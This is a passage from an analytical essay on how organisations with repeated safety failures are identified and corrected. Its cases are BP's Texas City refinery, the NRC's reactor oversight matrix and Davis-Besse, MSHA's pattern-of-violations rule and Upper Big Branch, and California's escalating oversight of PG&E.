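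The open stack itself survived a series of proposals and decisions that could have removed it:

| Date | Opportunity | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Amoco's planners proposed eliminating open stacks | The company set aside no separate money, as regulators seemed unlikely to require it |
| 1992–94 | The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, cited relief valves on another unit for discharging to an unsafe place | Amoco contested the citation; OSHA withdrew it and did not return to check |
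| 1993 | A site-wide project would have replaced the stacks with flares | Amoco rejected the cost of $400 million |
| 1997 | The unit's drum and stack needed replacing | Amoco installed similar equipment |
| 2002 | Contractors asked whether a new flare line should also serve the unit | The refinery manager kept to the original project; a smaller line could save $150,000 |
| 2002–03 | An environmental project considered connecting the drum to a flare | BP narrowed the project as its estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million |

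Amoco's safety standard required a flare or closed system whenever a site made major modifications. BP's managers argued that the 1997 work was a like-for-like replacement, but the standard made no exception for those.

Computer records show that in the five years before the explosion, the liquid in this tower rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Nobody reported it. This is another example of the normalisation of deviance, as operators learned from each safe startup that a high level did no harm. A single overfilled tower would be weak evidence about BP, because overfilling is common throughout the industry. One expert's review of 900 tower malfunctions found that trouble started most often at the base of the tower, and that half of the problems there involved high liquid levels.

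In December 2005, less than nine months after the explosion, operators at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled a tower during a startup. A newly installed level gauge had failed.

### Who knew, and who controlled the money

In 2002 a new director of BP's businesses in the area decided that the refinery's equipment was "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which London executives also saw. The study warned of a possible major incident, citing more than 80 releases of flammable substances in two years, and recommended $235 million of extra maintenance. A follow-up analysis in October attributed the refinery's condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. That month, BP's head of refining told his managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode", and the manager of the part of the refinery that later exploded told supervisors to cut spending, including on new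 training courses.

The warnings continued for two and a half years. In 2003 auditors found the refinery's assets in poor condition and safety actions overdue. In November 2004 its leaders showed supervisors a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work". In January 2005 the Telos Group, a consultancy that had surveyed 1,080 employees, reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe among them. Senior executives saw the consultancy's main findings at a Houston meeting in February.

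Hindsight makes this sequence look more conclusive than it was. None of these warnings predicted an overfilled tower, and the money requested in 2002 was mostly for tanks, docks and utilities, not for the units that process oil. The most quoted warning is from the safety plan of March 2005, which predicted that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". But 23 people had died there in 30 years, so this was little more than a prediction that deaths would continue at the past rate. If those deaths had been independent, the chance of at least one in any twelve months would have been about 54 per cent.

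The written information managers had was still enough to require action. They knew that inspections were late, equipment was failing and workers were afraid. Before the startup, they also knew that the tower's level gauge, its sight glass and a pressure valve were not working properly, but the startup went ahead.

The people who knew most about the refinery's condition did not have the final say over its budget. The refinery's manager had commissioned the Telos survey and accepted its results. In late 2004 BP's refining executives asked for a 25 per cent budget cut for 2005. The manager argued that this was too deep for a plant in that condition, but he got less than half of the cut reversed. The refinery had just made more than $1 billion in profit, more than any other BP refinery, so the company could have afforded to leave the budget alone.

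But London did not simply ignore him. In July 2004 the refinery's leaders presented the chief executive of BP's refining and marketing business with a strategy of relying "wherever possible on more people-dependent and operational controls" instead of new equipment, and acknowledged that this left less room for human error. After the explosion a senior BP safety executive said the company's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because the injury rate was improving.

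BP's directors probably knew less. The reports they received left out the three major accidents of 2004. The Baker Panel found that figures for individual refineries were merged into totals as they passed up the company, and that executives either did not receive warnings about particular refineries or did not respond effectively to those they received. The directors have some defence if they were not told, but they had not made anyone on the board responsible for checking how BP prevented major accidents.

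### One budget behind many faults

There is evidence linking three seemingly separate problems at Texas City to cost cutting: a missing flare, an untrained operator and a broken alarm. Between 1998 and 2004 BP halved the local training budget and reduced the training staff from 28 to eight. The head of training said managers had refused, because of the cost, to buy simulators on which operators could have practised a difficult startup. Budget cuts also delayed the relief valve study. In 2003 maintenance staff in that part of the refinery complained that cost cutting usually removed the improvements that would have made equipment more reliable.

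The most direct evidence comes from the $30 million fire in March 2004, which started when a furnace pipe burst. Workers had found during a shutdown that the pipe wall was thinning, but had not repaired it before the restart. BP's investigators, who included the refinery's maintenance manager, blamed "intimidation to meet schedule and budget" and concluded that the company had made it normal to put off repairs. Their report came a year before the explosion, so hindsight about the tower could not have influenced it.

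Pay may have had a similar effect. Cost measures made up half of the site's bonus scheme and safety measures a tenth, and the injury rate was the only safety measure in 2003 and 2004. In 2003 BP stopped counting the completion of process safety actions towards bonuses. The completion rate fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager blamed the change in the bonus formula. The timing is consistent with his explanation, but one site's figures before and after a change cannot prove it.

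Budget cuts could explain nearly any failure, so it is worth looking for evidence against that explanation, and there is some. The Chemical Safety Board thought that Amoco's standard already required a flare in 1985, well before most of the cuts. The refinery's maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, although breakdowns accounted for much of the increase. The benchmarking firm Solomon Associates found that the refinery spent more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity. Two workers scalded to death in September 2004 had followed the established procedure for isolating their pump, and the investigators' main recommendations concerned that procedure and the design of the pipework.

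The two inquiries also reached different conclusions about money. The Chemical Safety Board found that cost-cutting by BP's senior executives had impaired process safety. The Baker Panel lacked the information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety projects. These findings are compatible, because a manager can save $150,000 on a flare line without thinking of it as a safety decision. Intent matters less in deciding who should run the refinery than whether managers would keep making such decisions.

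### Who found the problems first

BP's own auditors, engineers and hired consultants had found most of what was wrong with the Texas City refinery before the explosion. Texas City is therefore a poor example of the pattern in which outsiders keep finding faults that an organisation has missed because its managers either are not looking or do not want to know.

Regulators had barely examined the refinery before 2005, so the lack of outside findings was no evidence that it was safe. OSHA had carried out only one process safety inspection there despite several fatal accidents over 30 years, according to CBS News' *Probe Of 2005 BP Blast Cites Lax Oversight*. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 "willful" violations, its most serious class, which in law means intentional disregard or plain indifference. BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in the agency's history. Even then, OSHA did not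 fully inspect the refinery's other 29 units.

Outsiders found two things that BP had missed. Investigators were the first to go through the computer records of the tower's earlier startups, which managers could have consulted at any time. BP also had a program for logging departures from safe limits, but nobody had set a limit for the liquid level in this tower or switched on the feature that reported to managers.

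Outsiders also traced the causes further up the company. BP's own inquiry stopped at the refinery's management, while federal investigators found failings at every level of the corporation, according to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*. People running an internal inquiry have an obvious reason to stop below those who commissioned it. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the federal agency, called the explosion "the inevitable result of a series of actions" by BP's executives and board, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. "Inevitable" goes too far, because the same explosion might have killed nobody if the trailers had been elsewhere.

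BP had less excuse for missing the wider lesson, because the British safety regulator had already written it down. After three incidents in 2000 at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, the regulator criticised the company for putting short-term costs first and for lacking a consistent strategy to prevent major accidents. In 2004 three BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article about the lessons of Grangemouth and warned that ordinary injury figures were a poor guide to process safety.

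### Texas City against other refineries

A bad year may be no more than bad luck. If an organisation can expect one serious incident a year, and incidents occur independently at a steady average rate, a formula called the Poisson distribution gives the chance of any particular number. As an illustration, the chance of four or more in a year is

1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.019,

or about 1.9 per cent. This looks like strong evidence against the management of any organisation that has four. But among 50 equally well-run organisations, about one will have four or more in a given year by chance, and it will be the one in the news. A regulator that sets a numerical threshold has to allow for this. A second bad year is much stronger evidence. The chance that a particular organisation has four or more incidents two years running is about 1 in 2,800, and even among 50 organisations it would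 happen to one of them only about 2 per cent of the time.

Texas City had six serious incidents in about a year and a half, from the furnace fire of March 2004 to an equipment failure in August 2005 that caused $2 million of damage. If one a year is normal, the chance of six or more in that time is about 0.4 per cent. But the refinery was BP's largest, and its managers described it as the most complex in the world by a factor of two. If its normal rate was two a year, the chance rises to about 8 per cent. Both figures are rough, partly because the period was chosen after the incidents. The result depends heavily on which refineries count as comparable.

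Comparisons with other plants put Texas City close to the bottom. In 2004 Solomon ranked it last of 29 refineries on the Gulf Coast, and 79th of 82 in the country, for the share of time its equipment was fit to run. Contractors who worked at other plants in the area told the Telos consultants about hazards they would not find elsewhere. Over five years the refinery accounted for 45 per cent of the money that BP's refineries lost through process safety incidents. None of this directly compares accident rates. Solomon did not measure process safety, and one large fire can account for most of a dollar total.

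The Baker Panel found a very open and trusting atmosphere at BP's Cherry Point refinery, in Washington state, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Since all of them answered to the same executives, local management or the previous owners must have made some difference. But the panel also found complacency about serious risks and tolerance of unsafe practices at all five refineries, and a new manager at Texas City could not have corrected that. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt blamed the top of the company, writing that "safety culture is created at the top." The differences between the refineries suggest that this is only partly true.

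The panel made no findings about other oil companies and doubted that such problems were limited to BP, so its report cannot show that BP was worse run than its competitors.

### Nine plant managers

Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and early 2007, five of them between 2001 and 2003. The Telos consultants wrote that they had never seen so many leadership changes in so short a time, and that safety initiatives had lasted no longer than the people who started them. The Baker Panel also thought high turnover among BP's plant managers had weakened leadership on process safety.

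Workers told the consultants that injuries and overspending counted against a manager straight away, whereas a corroded pipe might not burst until "someone else's watch". A manager who expected to leave within two years could cut inspections, meet the budget and be gone before anything failed. BP later changed its chief executive too, but replacing managers frequently was already part of the problem at the refinery.

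## How regulators turn repeated findings into action against management

Applying the five tests takes judgement, and a company that has to shut a plant as a result will probably call the regulator biased. Two American regulators have therefore written fixed rules for when separate findings together count as an organisation-wide problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts reactors into columns by how serious their faults are. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) counts serious violations at each mine and can declare that they form a pattern. Fixed rules are predictable and hard to bend for a favoured company, but they work only on what inspectors have found and recorded. Both rules have failed, the NRC's at the Davis-Besse reactor in 2002 and MSHA's at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in 2010.

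### From colours to columns

The NRC introduced its Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000. It covers seven areas, called cornerstones, including the systems that limit an accident, emergency planning and security. When inspectors find a deficiency, the staff colour it by its safety significance: Green for very low, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. Companies also report performance indicators every quarter, which the NRC colours in the same way. White and Yellow used to have more serious-sounding labels. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025), a paper from the NRC's top staff official to its commissioners, described White as "low to moderate" and Yellow as "substantial".

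The colours determine a plant's place in a table called the Action Matrix. The version below follows the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a manual chapter issued on 14 May.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the company has to do | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the company identified itself | Fix the faults through its own programme | Routine inspections |
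| 2 | Any other White results | Explain the causes | An extra inspection; a middle manager meets the company |
| 3 | One Yellow | Also work out whether its safety culture contributed | A broader inspection; the regional head meets senior managers |
| 4 | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | Write an improvement plan, commission an outside review of its safety culture and meet the commissioners | Its broadest inspection; a letter recording the company's commitments; possibly an order, up to a shutdown |
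| 5 | The NRC doubts that the company can or will protect the public | Commission an outside review of its safety culture and meet the commissioners | A shutdown order |

The NRC puts a plant in Column 5 for unacceptable performance, which is not defined by a set number of findings. One of the NRC's examples is "a pattern of failure of licensee management controls" to stop serious problems recurring (the licensee is the company that runs the plant). This is the closest the matrix comes to a judgment on managers. The NRC generally expects a plant to have been in Column 4 first.

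Suppose in February 2027 inspectors at Saltmarsh, an invented plant, discover that a backup generator failed because technicians had fitted the wrong part. The NRC rates the finding White, and Saltmarsh moves to Column 2. By June the inspectors have two more White findings, about a pump and a battery. Before the 2026 revision, three open White findings in one area would have put Saltmarsh in Column 3, where it would have had to examine its safety culture. Under the revised rules, it stays in Column 2. Its managers must look for a common cause only if the findings belong to the same cornerstone. If their own staff had identified the battery fault, that finding would not count.

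In August inspectors find that a cooling valve has been stuck for months. The NRC rates the finding Yellow, which puts Saltmarsh in Column 3. Saltmarsh repairs the valve, but the following March inspectors find another fault that the NRC also rates Yellow. A finding counts from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors present it, so the new one counts from 1 January. If the NRC closed the valve finding on 30 December, Saltmarsh has one Yellow and belongs in Column 3. If the NRC closed it on 10 January, the two findings overlap and Saltmarsh moves to Column 4, where its executives have to meet the commissioners and pay outsiders to review the plant's safety culture.

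A company cannot leave Column 4 just by having one good quarter. Saltmarsh stays there until inspectors have checked the commitments in its letter, even if it has no open findings, and the NRC can continue some of the extra oversight for two more years.

### Small findings with a common cause

Because the colours measure each fault separately, a plant with dozens of trivial faults and one underlying cause could remain in Column 1. For such cases, the NRC has a second system, in which inspectors assign findings to three "cross-cutting" areas: human performance, problem identification and resolution (whether the plant finds and fixes its own faults), and whether staff feel free to raise safety concerns. Within twelve months, twenty findings about human performance or twelve about problem identification and resolution make a "theme". One finding about raising concerns is enough if it affected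 more than one person.

The consequences take years to arrive. Suppose Saltmarsh has 22 human performance findings in 2027 and continues at that rate. The NRC reviews findings for common themes every six months, so it records a human performance theme early in 2028 and again that summer. At the third review, early in 2029, it opens a formal cross-cutting issue. That summer, it can ask for an assessment of safety culture. Senior officials can take the matter to the company's board of directors only in 2030, after the NRC has tried its other options.

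Between 2015 and 2025, according to Gavrilas, plants crossed the threshold for a whole area 12 times, but the NRC opened only two cross-cutting issues. It would have recorded 89 themes under its pre-2015 threshold of four findings with the same narrower cause. NRC staff concluded that companies were correcting these problems without being pushed, though some inspectors thought the thresholds were too high.

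The same paper contains good evidence for the inspectors' view. An NRC review found that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of Column 1 within a year, and nearly twice as likely to have an event the agency classes as an accident precursor. A count that predicts trouble a year ahead is worth acting on sooner, even though the review does not prove that a shared cause led to the decline. In January 2026 the commissioners told the staff to reconsider the thresholds (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

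### Whether White findings should add up

At the same time, the commissioners ended the rule that several White findings could move a plant to Column 3. Gavrilas had argued that each White finding is of limited significance and should get its own proportionate response, as Green findings do. No plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated White findings since 2015. She acknowledged that a declining plant might stay in Column 2 too long, and that inspectors would lose the independent look at safety culture that comes with Column 3. She noted that the NRC could depart from the matrix if a plant needed more attention. The NRC's list of past departures includes extra oversight of the San Onofre plant in California in 2010.

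One commissioner, Marzano, voted against the change and called it premature in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*. The NRC was about to stop counting White findings that companies identify themselves, and he argued that three of the remaining kind might be a good indicator of a badly run plant. He also expected changes to the way inspectors screen findings and wanted to know the combined effect of these changes first. The screening changes took effect on 18 May 2026, four days after the new matrix, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

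Marzano seems to have the better argument. No plant triggered the old rule in ten years, so keeping it took very little effort. Gavrilas counted 84 findings of White or worse from 2015 to 2024, which is about 0.09 a year for each of some 95 reactors. If findings were independent, an average reactor would have three or more in a year about once in 9,000 years. A reactor that did have three would almost certainly differ from the average in some way, and its managers would be an obvious place to look. Findings may well come in clusters, and the old rule was useful because it could detect them.

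Giving companies credit for finding their own faults is easier to defend. The staff thought companies had identified about 20 per cent of White findings themselves, and counting those findings against the companies gave managers a reason not to look for faults. The new rule partly removes that penalty, though companies will now argue with inspectors over who found a fault first.

### The hole in Davis-Besse

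Davis-Besse, a reactor on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, had good ratings from the NRC when it came close to a serious accident. Its cooling water contained boric acid, which corrodes carbon steel but does little to stainless steel. For years the water had seeped through cracks in a nozzle on the reactor head, the thick carbon steel lid of the vessel. In March 2002 workers repairing the nozzle found that the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only the vessel's stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back the pressure.

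The owner, FirstEnergy, had plenty of warning. Its staff had left boric acid deposits on the head after refuelling shutdowns, and its managers had repeatedly postponed a modification that would have made the head easier to inspect and clean. Boric acid clogged the air coolers in the reactor building, and rust-coloured particles blocked the filters of radiation monitors. Staff blamed leaking flanges, a familiar problem, and cleaned the coolers and changed the filters more often. The NRC's inspectors at the plant knew about both problems and did not connect them with corrosion either.

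In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked operators of the reactors most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the reactor, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that they did so in large part to spare the company money, which the NRC's chairman disputed. The hole later found in the reactor had been growing for years, so an inspection six or seven weeks earlier would have found much the same damage. The missed signs of damage are therefore stronger evidence against the company's managers than the delay, and they count against the regulator as well.

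The matrix did not prevent any of this, because inspectors can rate only problems that somebody has noticed. The NRC eventually rated the corrosion Red, which is enough to put a plant in Column 4, but by then the reactor had been out of service for more than a year.

The NRC responded much more strongly after the discovery. It removed Davis-Besse from the matrix and put it under a special oversight panel, which it uses for plants shut down with serious performance problems. The panel's restart checklist covered equipment, including a replacement head, as well as the company's explanation of why it had missed the corrosion, its corrective action programme and the effectiveness of its organisation. FirstEnergy replaced most of the plant's senior managers and hired outsiders to assess its safety culture.

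The NRC allowed a restart in March 2004, just over two years after the shutdown. It ordered independent assessments of operations, engineering, corrective action and safety culture for the next five years, so it did not treat the new managers as proof that the problem was over. In 2005 it proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest until then. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the NRC about the plant's condition. FirstEnergy lost far more than either sum by going two years without selling electricity from the plant.

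The NRC also changed the matrix to add the use of independent assessments in December 2004, on the advice of its Davis-Besse task force, and to put more emphasis on safety culture in 2006, according to its manual's revision history. The 2006 revision introduced the safety culture reviews in Columns 3 to 5.

### Fewer hours of inspection

At Davis-Besse, the regulator had accepted much the same comfortable explanations as the operator. Allison MacFarlane, a former chair of the NRC, described a worse case in a CNN report, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026). She said the Fukushima meltdown followed years of collusion between the Japanese government and the plant's operator, with "self-inspections" that overlooked safety problems. She fears that the NRC is losing its independence under presidential orders to streamline it.

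In March 2026 the NRC approved a 38 per cent cut in the hours its inspectors spend on direct inspections each year. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change "right-size[s]" oversight and reflects the industry's high level of safety, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). Security inspections fall by half, as Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports.

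The industry's recent record partly supports Nieh. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reports that only five of 95 reactors were in Column 2 for 2025, and none was rated lower. Gavrilas also found that 65 per cent of the findings of White or worse between 2015 and 2024 came from self-revealing faults, follow-up of events, or checks by the NRC's resident inspectors, whom officials say the cuts will not affect. But a self-revealing fault has often come to light because it made something fail. The other 35 per cent of findings came from inspections of security, emergency planning and radiation safety. An NRC employee told Nilsen that the agency's staff "have found stuff the plants did not find".

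Good ratings also become weaker evidence of safety as inspections decline, because inspectors find fewer faults when they spend less time looking. If a plant has ten faults and inspectors would normally find each with a probability of 30 per cent, the chance that they find none is about 3 per cent. If the probability of finding each fault falls in proportion to inspection hours, to about 19 per cent, the chance of a clean record rises to 12 per cent, about four times as high, even though the plant is no safer.

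The inspection most relevant to management checks whether a plant finds and fixes its own problems. In 2023 the NRC's commissioners refused to let staff do the team version every three years instead of every two. But the procedure the NRC (2026) issued in September adopts the three-year interval, at 64 to 81 hours per site.

### A pattern of violations

MSHA's rule comes from the Mine Act of 1977 and applies to mines with a pattern of "significant and substantial" violations, meaning those reasonably likely to lead to a serious injury or illness. MSHA can send such a mine a notice. If inspectors find another significant and substantial violation within 90 days of the notice, MSHA orders miners withdrawn from the affected area until the company fixes the violation. Each further one brings another order, until inspectors check the entire mine and find none.

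Under the regulations, MSHA considers the number of citations along with orders over dangers that the operator failed to correct, violations caused by an unwarrantable failure to follow the rules, and other evidence of a serious safety management problem, such as the mine's accident record. MSHA then applies a numerical screen. One way to meet it requires, among other things, at least 50 serious violations in a year and an injury record worse than that of similar mines, which is a version of the peer comparison test.

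The rule was barely used before 2010, when the Labor Department's inspector general reported that the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had never successfully exercised the power in 32 years. The rule mattered most at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine owned by Massey Energy.

### How Upper Big Branch escaped

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine on 5 April 2010 killed 29 miners. A state investigation found that it was preventable and resulted from failures of safety systems, according to CNN's *US Mine Disasters Fast Facts* (2026). In 2009, inspectors had issued 515 citations and orders at the mine, including 48 withdrawal orders for serious violations that the operator knew about or should have known about. The mine's rate of such withdrawal orders was nearly 19 times the national rate.

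At the time, MSHA warned operators of a "potential pattern" of violations and gave them a chance to improve before it issued a pattern notice. Upper Big Branch received a warning in December 2007, reduced its serious violations enough to avoid the notice, and then got worse again. A company could avoid a notice with a few months of effort, after which its earlier violations largely stopped mattering. Under the test of recurrence after a fix, the relapse should have counted heavily against Massey's managers.

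The second way to avoid action was to contest citations, because MSHA counted a violation only after it had become final. After Congress raised the penalties in 2006, operators contested many more of them, and the cases piled up for years. If the threshold is 50 serious citations a year and a mine receives 60, contesting 20 lowers its official total to 40 while those cases are pending, even if it eventually loses them all. The rule therefore favoured companies that could afford lawyers, regardless of how safe their mines were.

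In 2009 an error in MSHA's screening program left out some of Upper Big Branch's citations. Without the error, the mine would have received another warning that autumn. Even a correct count would have been too low. MSHA later found that managers had warned crews underground when inspectors arrived, and had recorded some hazards in a second book but not in the official one. Deception like this could defeat any rule that depends on counting the violations inspectors find.

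It is less clear that a notice would have prevented the explosion. Another warning in autumn 2009 would have started another period for improvement, and Massey had already got through one. But under a full notice, each new serious violation would have stopped work in part of the mine, giving the company a strong financial reason to control the hazards.

MSHA closed two of these routes in 2013. It abolished the warning stage and began to count citations when inspectors issue them, without waiting for appeals. Mine operators objected that they could lose production over citations that a judge later threw out. That objection is valid, but waiting for appeals let a company postpone the rule for years. The NRC similarly counts a finding during any appeal once it has made its final decision on the finding's colour.

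### No notices for three years

According to *No Mine Operators have Pattern of Violations* (gHale, 2026), none of the country's about 12,000 mines met the criteria for a pattern notice in the year to 30 September 2026. It was the third year without one. Plant Services' *U.S. Department of Labor finds no mining operations have significant reoccurring violations* reports that the head of MSHA, Wayne Palmer, linked this to the record-low injury rate in 2025.

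Palmer may be right, but mines could also produce the same result by learning to stay just below the threshold. MSHA publishes an online calculator that shows operators how close they are. A manager who sees 45 serious violations might hire more roof bolters, or might argue with inspectors about how to classify the next five. Either way, the mine would receive no notice. The low injury rate only partly supports Palmer's explanation, since BP's Texas City refinery also had a record low injury rate shortly before it exploded. A better check would be whether mines cluster just under the thresholds, and whether those mines have more serious accidents than mines with similar violation counts had in the past.

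### What the regulators can require of managers

A pattern notice puts a mine's production at risk, which gives the owner a strong reason to fix hazards and perhaps to replace the manager who let them build up. But it does not require the owner to examine its budget, bonuses or managers. An owner could respond by sending an extra crew round ahead of the inspectors, and if the violations stopped, the notice would end.

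The NRC can look much further into an organisation. In Column 4 of its action matrix, it can make executives explain themselves in public, have outsiders examine their safety culture, and keep a reactor shut until it believes the answers. But the matrix does not include dismissing a chief executive or telling a board whom to appoint. The NRC has separate powers to remove individuals, but its influence on who runs a plant is mostly indirect.

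That influence can still be considerable. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group critical of the NRC, reports that when ratings began to fall at a plant owned by the Arizona Public Service Company, the owner blamed isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies. Extra inspections then found several more problems, the plant's reactors dropped into the third and fourth columns, and the owner replaced the plant's senior managers. At Davis-Besse, the owner also replaced the managers, while the NRC decided how much proof of improvement it wanted. At both plants, the new managers arrived along with extra inspections and pressure from the regulator, so neither case can show how much the new managers contributed to any later improvement.

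## Correcting an organisation without replacing its leaders

FirstEnergy replaced the senior managers at Davis-Besse, but a company with repeated incidents can also keep its leaders and change its equipment, rules or workload. California's largest utility, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), has gone through most of these remedies since 2010. Its equipment now starts fewer fires, though it is hard to tell which remedies caused the decline.

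### From a new valve to a shutdown

The narrowest remedy is to redesign the part that failed. If the solvent terminal fitted an emergency valve that does not corrode, the valve would close even if nobody had inspected it. But the inspection crew would still be too small to look after the gauges, hoses and pumps.

A corrective-action plan can cover every known deficiency, not only the part that failed. It works best when the problem is delay, as when BP repeatedly postponed the relief valve study at Texas City. But managers usually write these plans, and few will list their own cost target as a deficiency.

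A company can also change who reports to whom. If the terminal's safety executive answers to the board and can stop the unloading, the terminal manager can't overrule a safety decision to save time. NASA's safety staff lacked this independence. New reporting lines don't change what the company rewards, though, and a supervisor who loses a bonus by stopping work will rarely stop it.

Outside monitors help when executives control what the board and the regulator hear. A monitor who visited BP's refineries and read their records could have told the directors what the company's reports left out. But most monitors can't order a company to spend money, and they leave when their contract ends.

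A limit on output reduces the pressure to hurry. If a regulator allows the terminal 20 lorries a day, nobody gains by skipping an inspection to unload a twenty-first. The American aviation regulator limited Boeing's production of the 737 MAX in this way. But the terminal's operator might not use the spare time for inspections, and the lost income could lead it to cut the crew again.

Suspension stops the hazardous work and lets a regulator demand proof of improvement before a restart. The NRC did this at Davis-Besse, and some AI developers paused training in 2026. But every idle day costs money, so managers have a strong reason to restart early. The old budget and bonuses also return with the restart unless somebody has changed them. Suspension is impractical when the public depends on the service. California can't shut down PG&E without cutting off hospitals, so the nearest equivalent is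 to switch off particular power lines in dangerous weather.

### From San Bruno to the Camp Fire

On 9 September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded under San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, and killed eight people. Federal investigators found the immediate cause, a defective weld, in a section of pipe from the 1950s that PG&E's records wrongly described as seamless. The organisational cause was that the company kept unreliable records and used them to decide which pipes to inspect and how.

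In 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of breaking pipeline safety rules and obstructing the investigation. A judge put the company on probation for five years from January 2017, with an outside monitor. During that probation, on 8 November 2018, a worn metal hook broke on an electricity tower nearly a century old. The live line it had held up started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

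PG&E failed to find two unrelated, decades-old parts that were about to fail, a weld in a gas pipe and a hook on a tower. The first remedies concentrated on gas. The court added conditions about trees and power lines only after PG&E's electrical equipment had started a series of fires. The court's monitor later found "material shortcomings" in PG&E's tree clearance and tower inspections, according to NBC Bay Area's *Court Monitor Slams PG&E for 'Material Shortcomings' in Fire Safety Efforts*. When the probation ended in January 2022, the judge wrote that it had failed to rehabilitate the company.

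### California's six steps

PG&E entered bankruptcy in 2019 because of the fires. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, let it emerge in 2020 on condition that it accept a special scheme of escalating supervision. The table is based on the CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process*.

| Step | What can trigger it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No approved wildfire plan; poor reporting; too little progress on safety targets or risk-based spending; breach of the bankruptcy conditions | PG&E writes a corrective-action plan within 20 days, and its chief risk officer approves it |
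| 2 | Failure of the Step 1 plan; an incident that destroys at least 1,000 homes or businesses and appears to result from broken rules or imprudent management; poor reliability; failure to report a systemic safety problem | More inspections; the chief risk officer and a representative of the board's safety committee report to the CPUC every quarter |
| 3 | Failure of the Step 2 plan; loss of the state safety certificate | An independent monitor can help to write the plan, certify it and oversee it |
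| 4 | Failure of the Step 3 plan; long-running poor performance; violations or gross negligence that threaten the public; at least 1,000 homes or businesses destroyed through wilful misconduct or repeated serious violations; a wildfire caused by conscious disregard for safety; three years without a safety certificate | PG&E has to hire a chief restructuring officer from an outside list, who takes full responsibility for the plan |
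| 5 | Failure of the Step 4 plan | The CPUC asks a court for a receiver to run the company |
| 6 | The receiver can't restore safe service; PG&E has not put things right within 18 months; or a receiver is unavailable | The CPUC reviews PG&E's licence and can revoke it |

PG&E would normally go through the steps in order, but the CPUC can place it directly in a higher step if it finds serious enough misconduct. The executives keep full control for the first three steps, share it with the restructuring officer in the fourth and lose it in the fifth. So the CPUC decided in advance how many failed plans it would normally accept from the company's own managers, which few regulators do.

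### Trees on the wrong lines

The CPUC placed PG&E in Step 1 on 15 April 2021 for clearing trees in the wrong places. PG&E had cleared 1,878 miles of line in 2020 under its enhanced programme, but according to the CPUC's *Resolution M-4852* (2021), less than 5 per cent of that work was on its 20 riskiest lines under any of the three different rankings it had given the regulator. The regulator's staff found the problem by asking repeatedly, not from a report by PG&E, so the case fits the test of discovery by outsiders.

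PG&E explained, as the CPUC recorded in *Resolution M-4864* (2022), that it had been finishing work left over from 2019 and using a scoring system that gave wildfire no more weight than four other factors, including capacity and reliability. It had also aimed to do half of the work on the riskiest half of its circuits. That target was close to useless because, if the circuits were equally long, a manager who chose circuits at random could expect to meet it.

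The corrective-action plan set a much better target of doing more than 80 per cent of the work in the riskiest fifth of zones. PG&E did 98 per cent there in 2021 and 99.9 per cent in the first half of 2022. The CPUC (2022) announced on 1 December 2022 that the company had completed the required corrections, and released it from Step 1.

PG&E corrected an organisational cause by changing the target that had sent crews to the wrong lines. But the CPUC checked where the crews had worked, not whether their work had made fires less likely. It released PG&E even though its own safety staff had noted that the company had not used its risk model to compare wildfire risk before and after the 2021 work.

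Other problems came up while PG&E was in Step 1. The timeline in the CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E* shows that in the spring of 2021 the company told the regulator about missed inspections at hydroelectric substations and elsewhere, and that in August the regulator's president opened an inquiry into whether to move PG&E to a higher step. PG&E never moved to a higher step. In July 2021 its equipment had started the Dixie fire, for which it had paid out $1.9 billion by the end of 2025.

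### Ignitions up to 2025

The CPUC also ordered PG&E to accept an independent safety monitor for five years, rejecting its request for a shorter period, according to RTO Insider's *independent safety monitor (ISM)*. The consultancy Filsinger Energy Partners has been the monitor since January 2022. The figures below come from its *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026); the last two columns are sums from the report's table of fire sizes. Most of the data come from PG&E, and the monitor generally did not check them.

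| Year | All ignitions by PG&E equipment | Fires that spread over a metre in high-threat districts | Fires of 100 acres or more in those districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 855 | 199 | 16 |
| 2018 | 950 | 147 | 2 |
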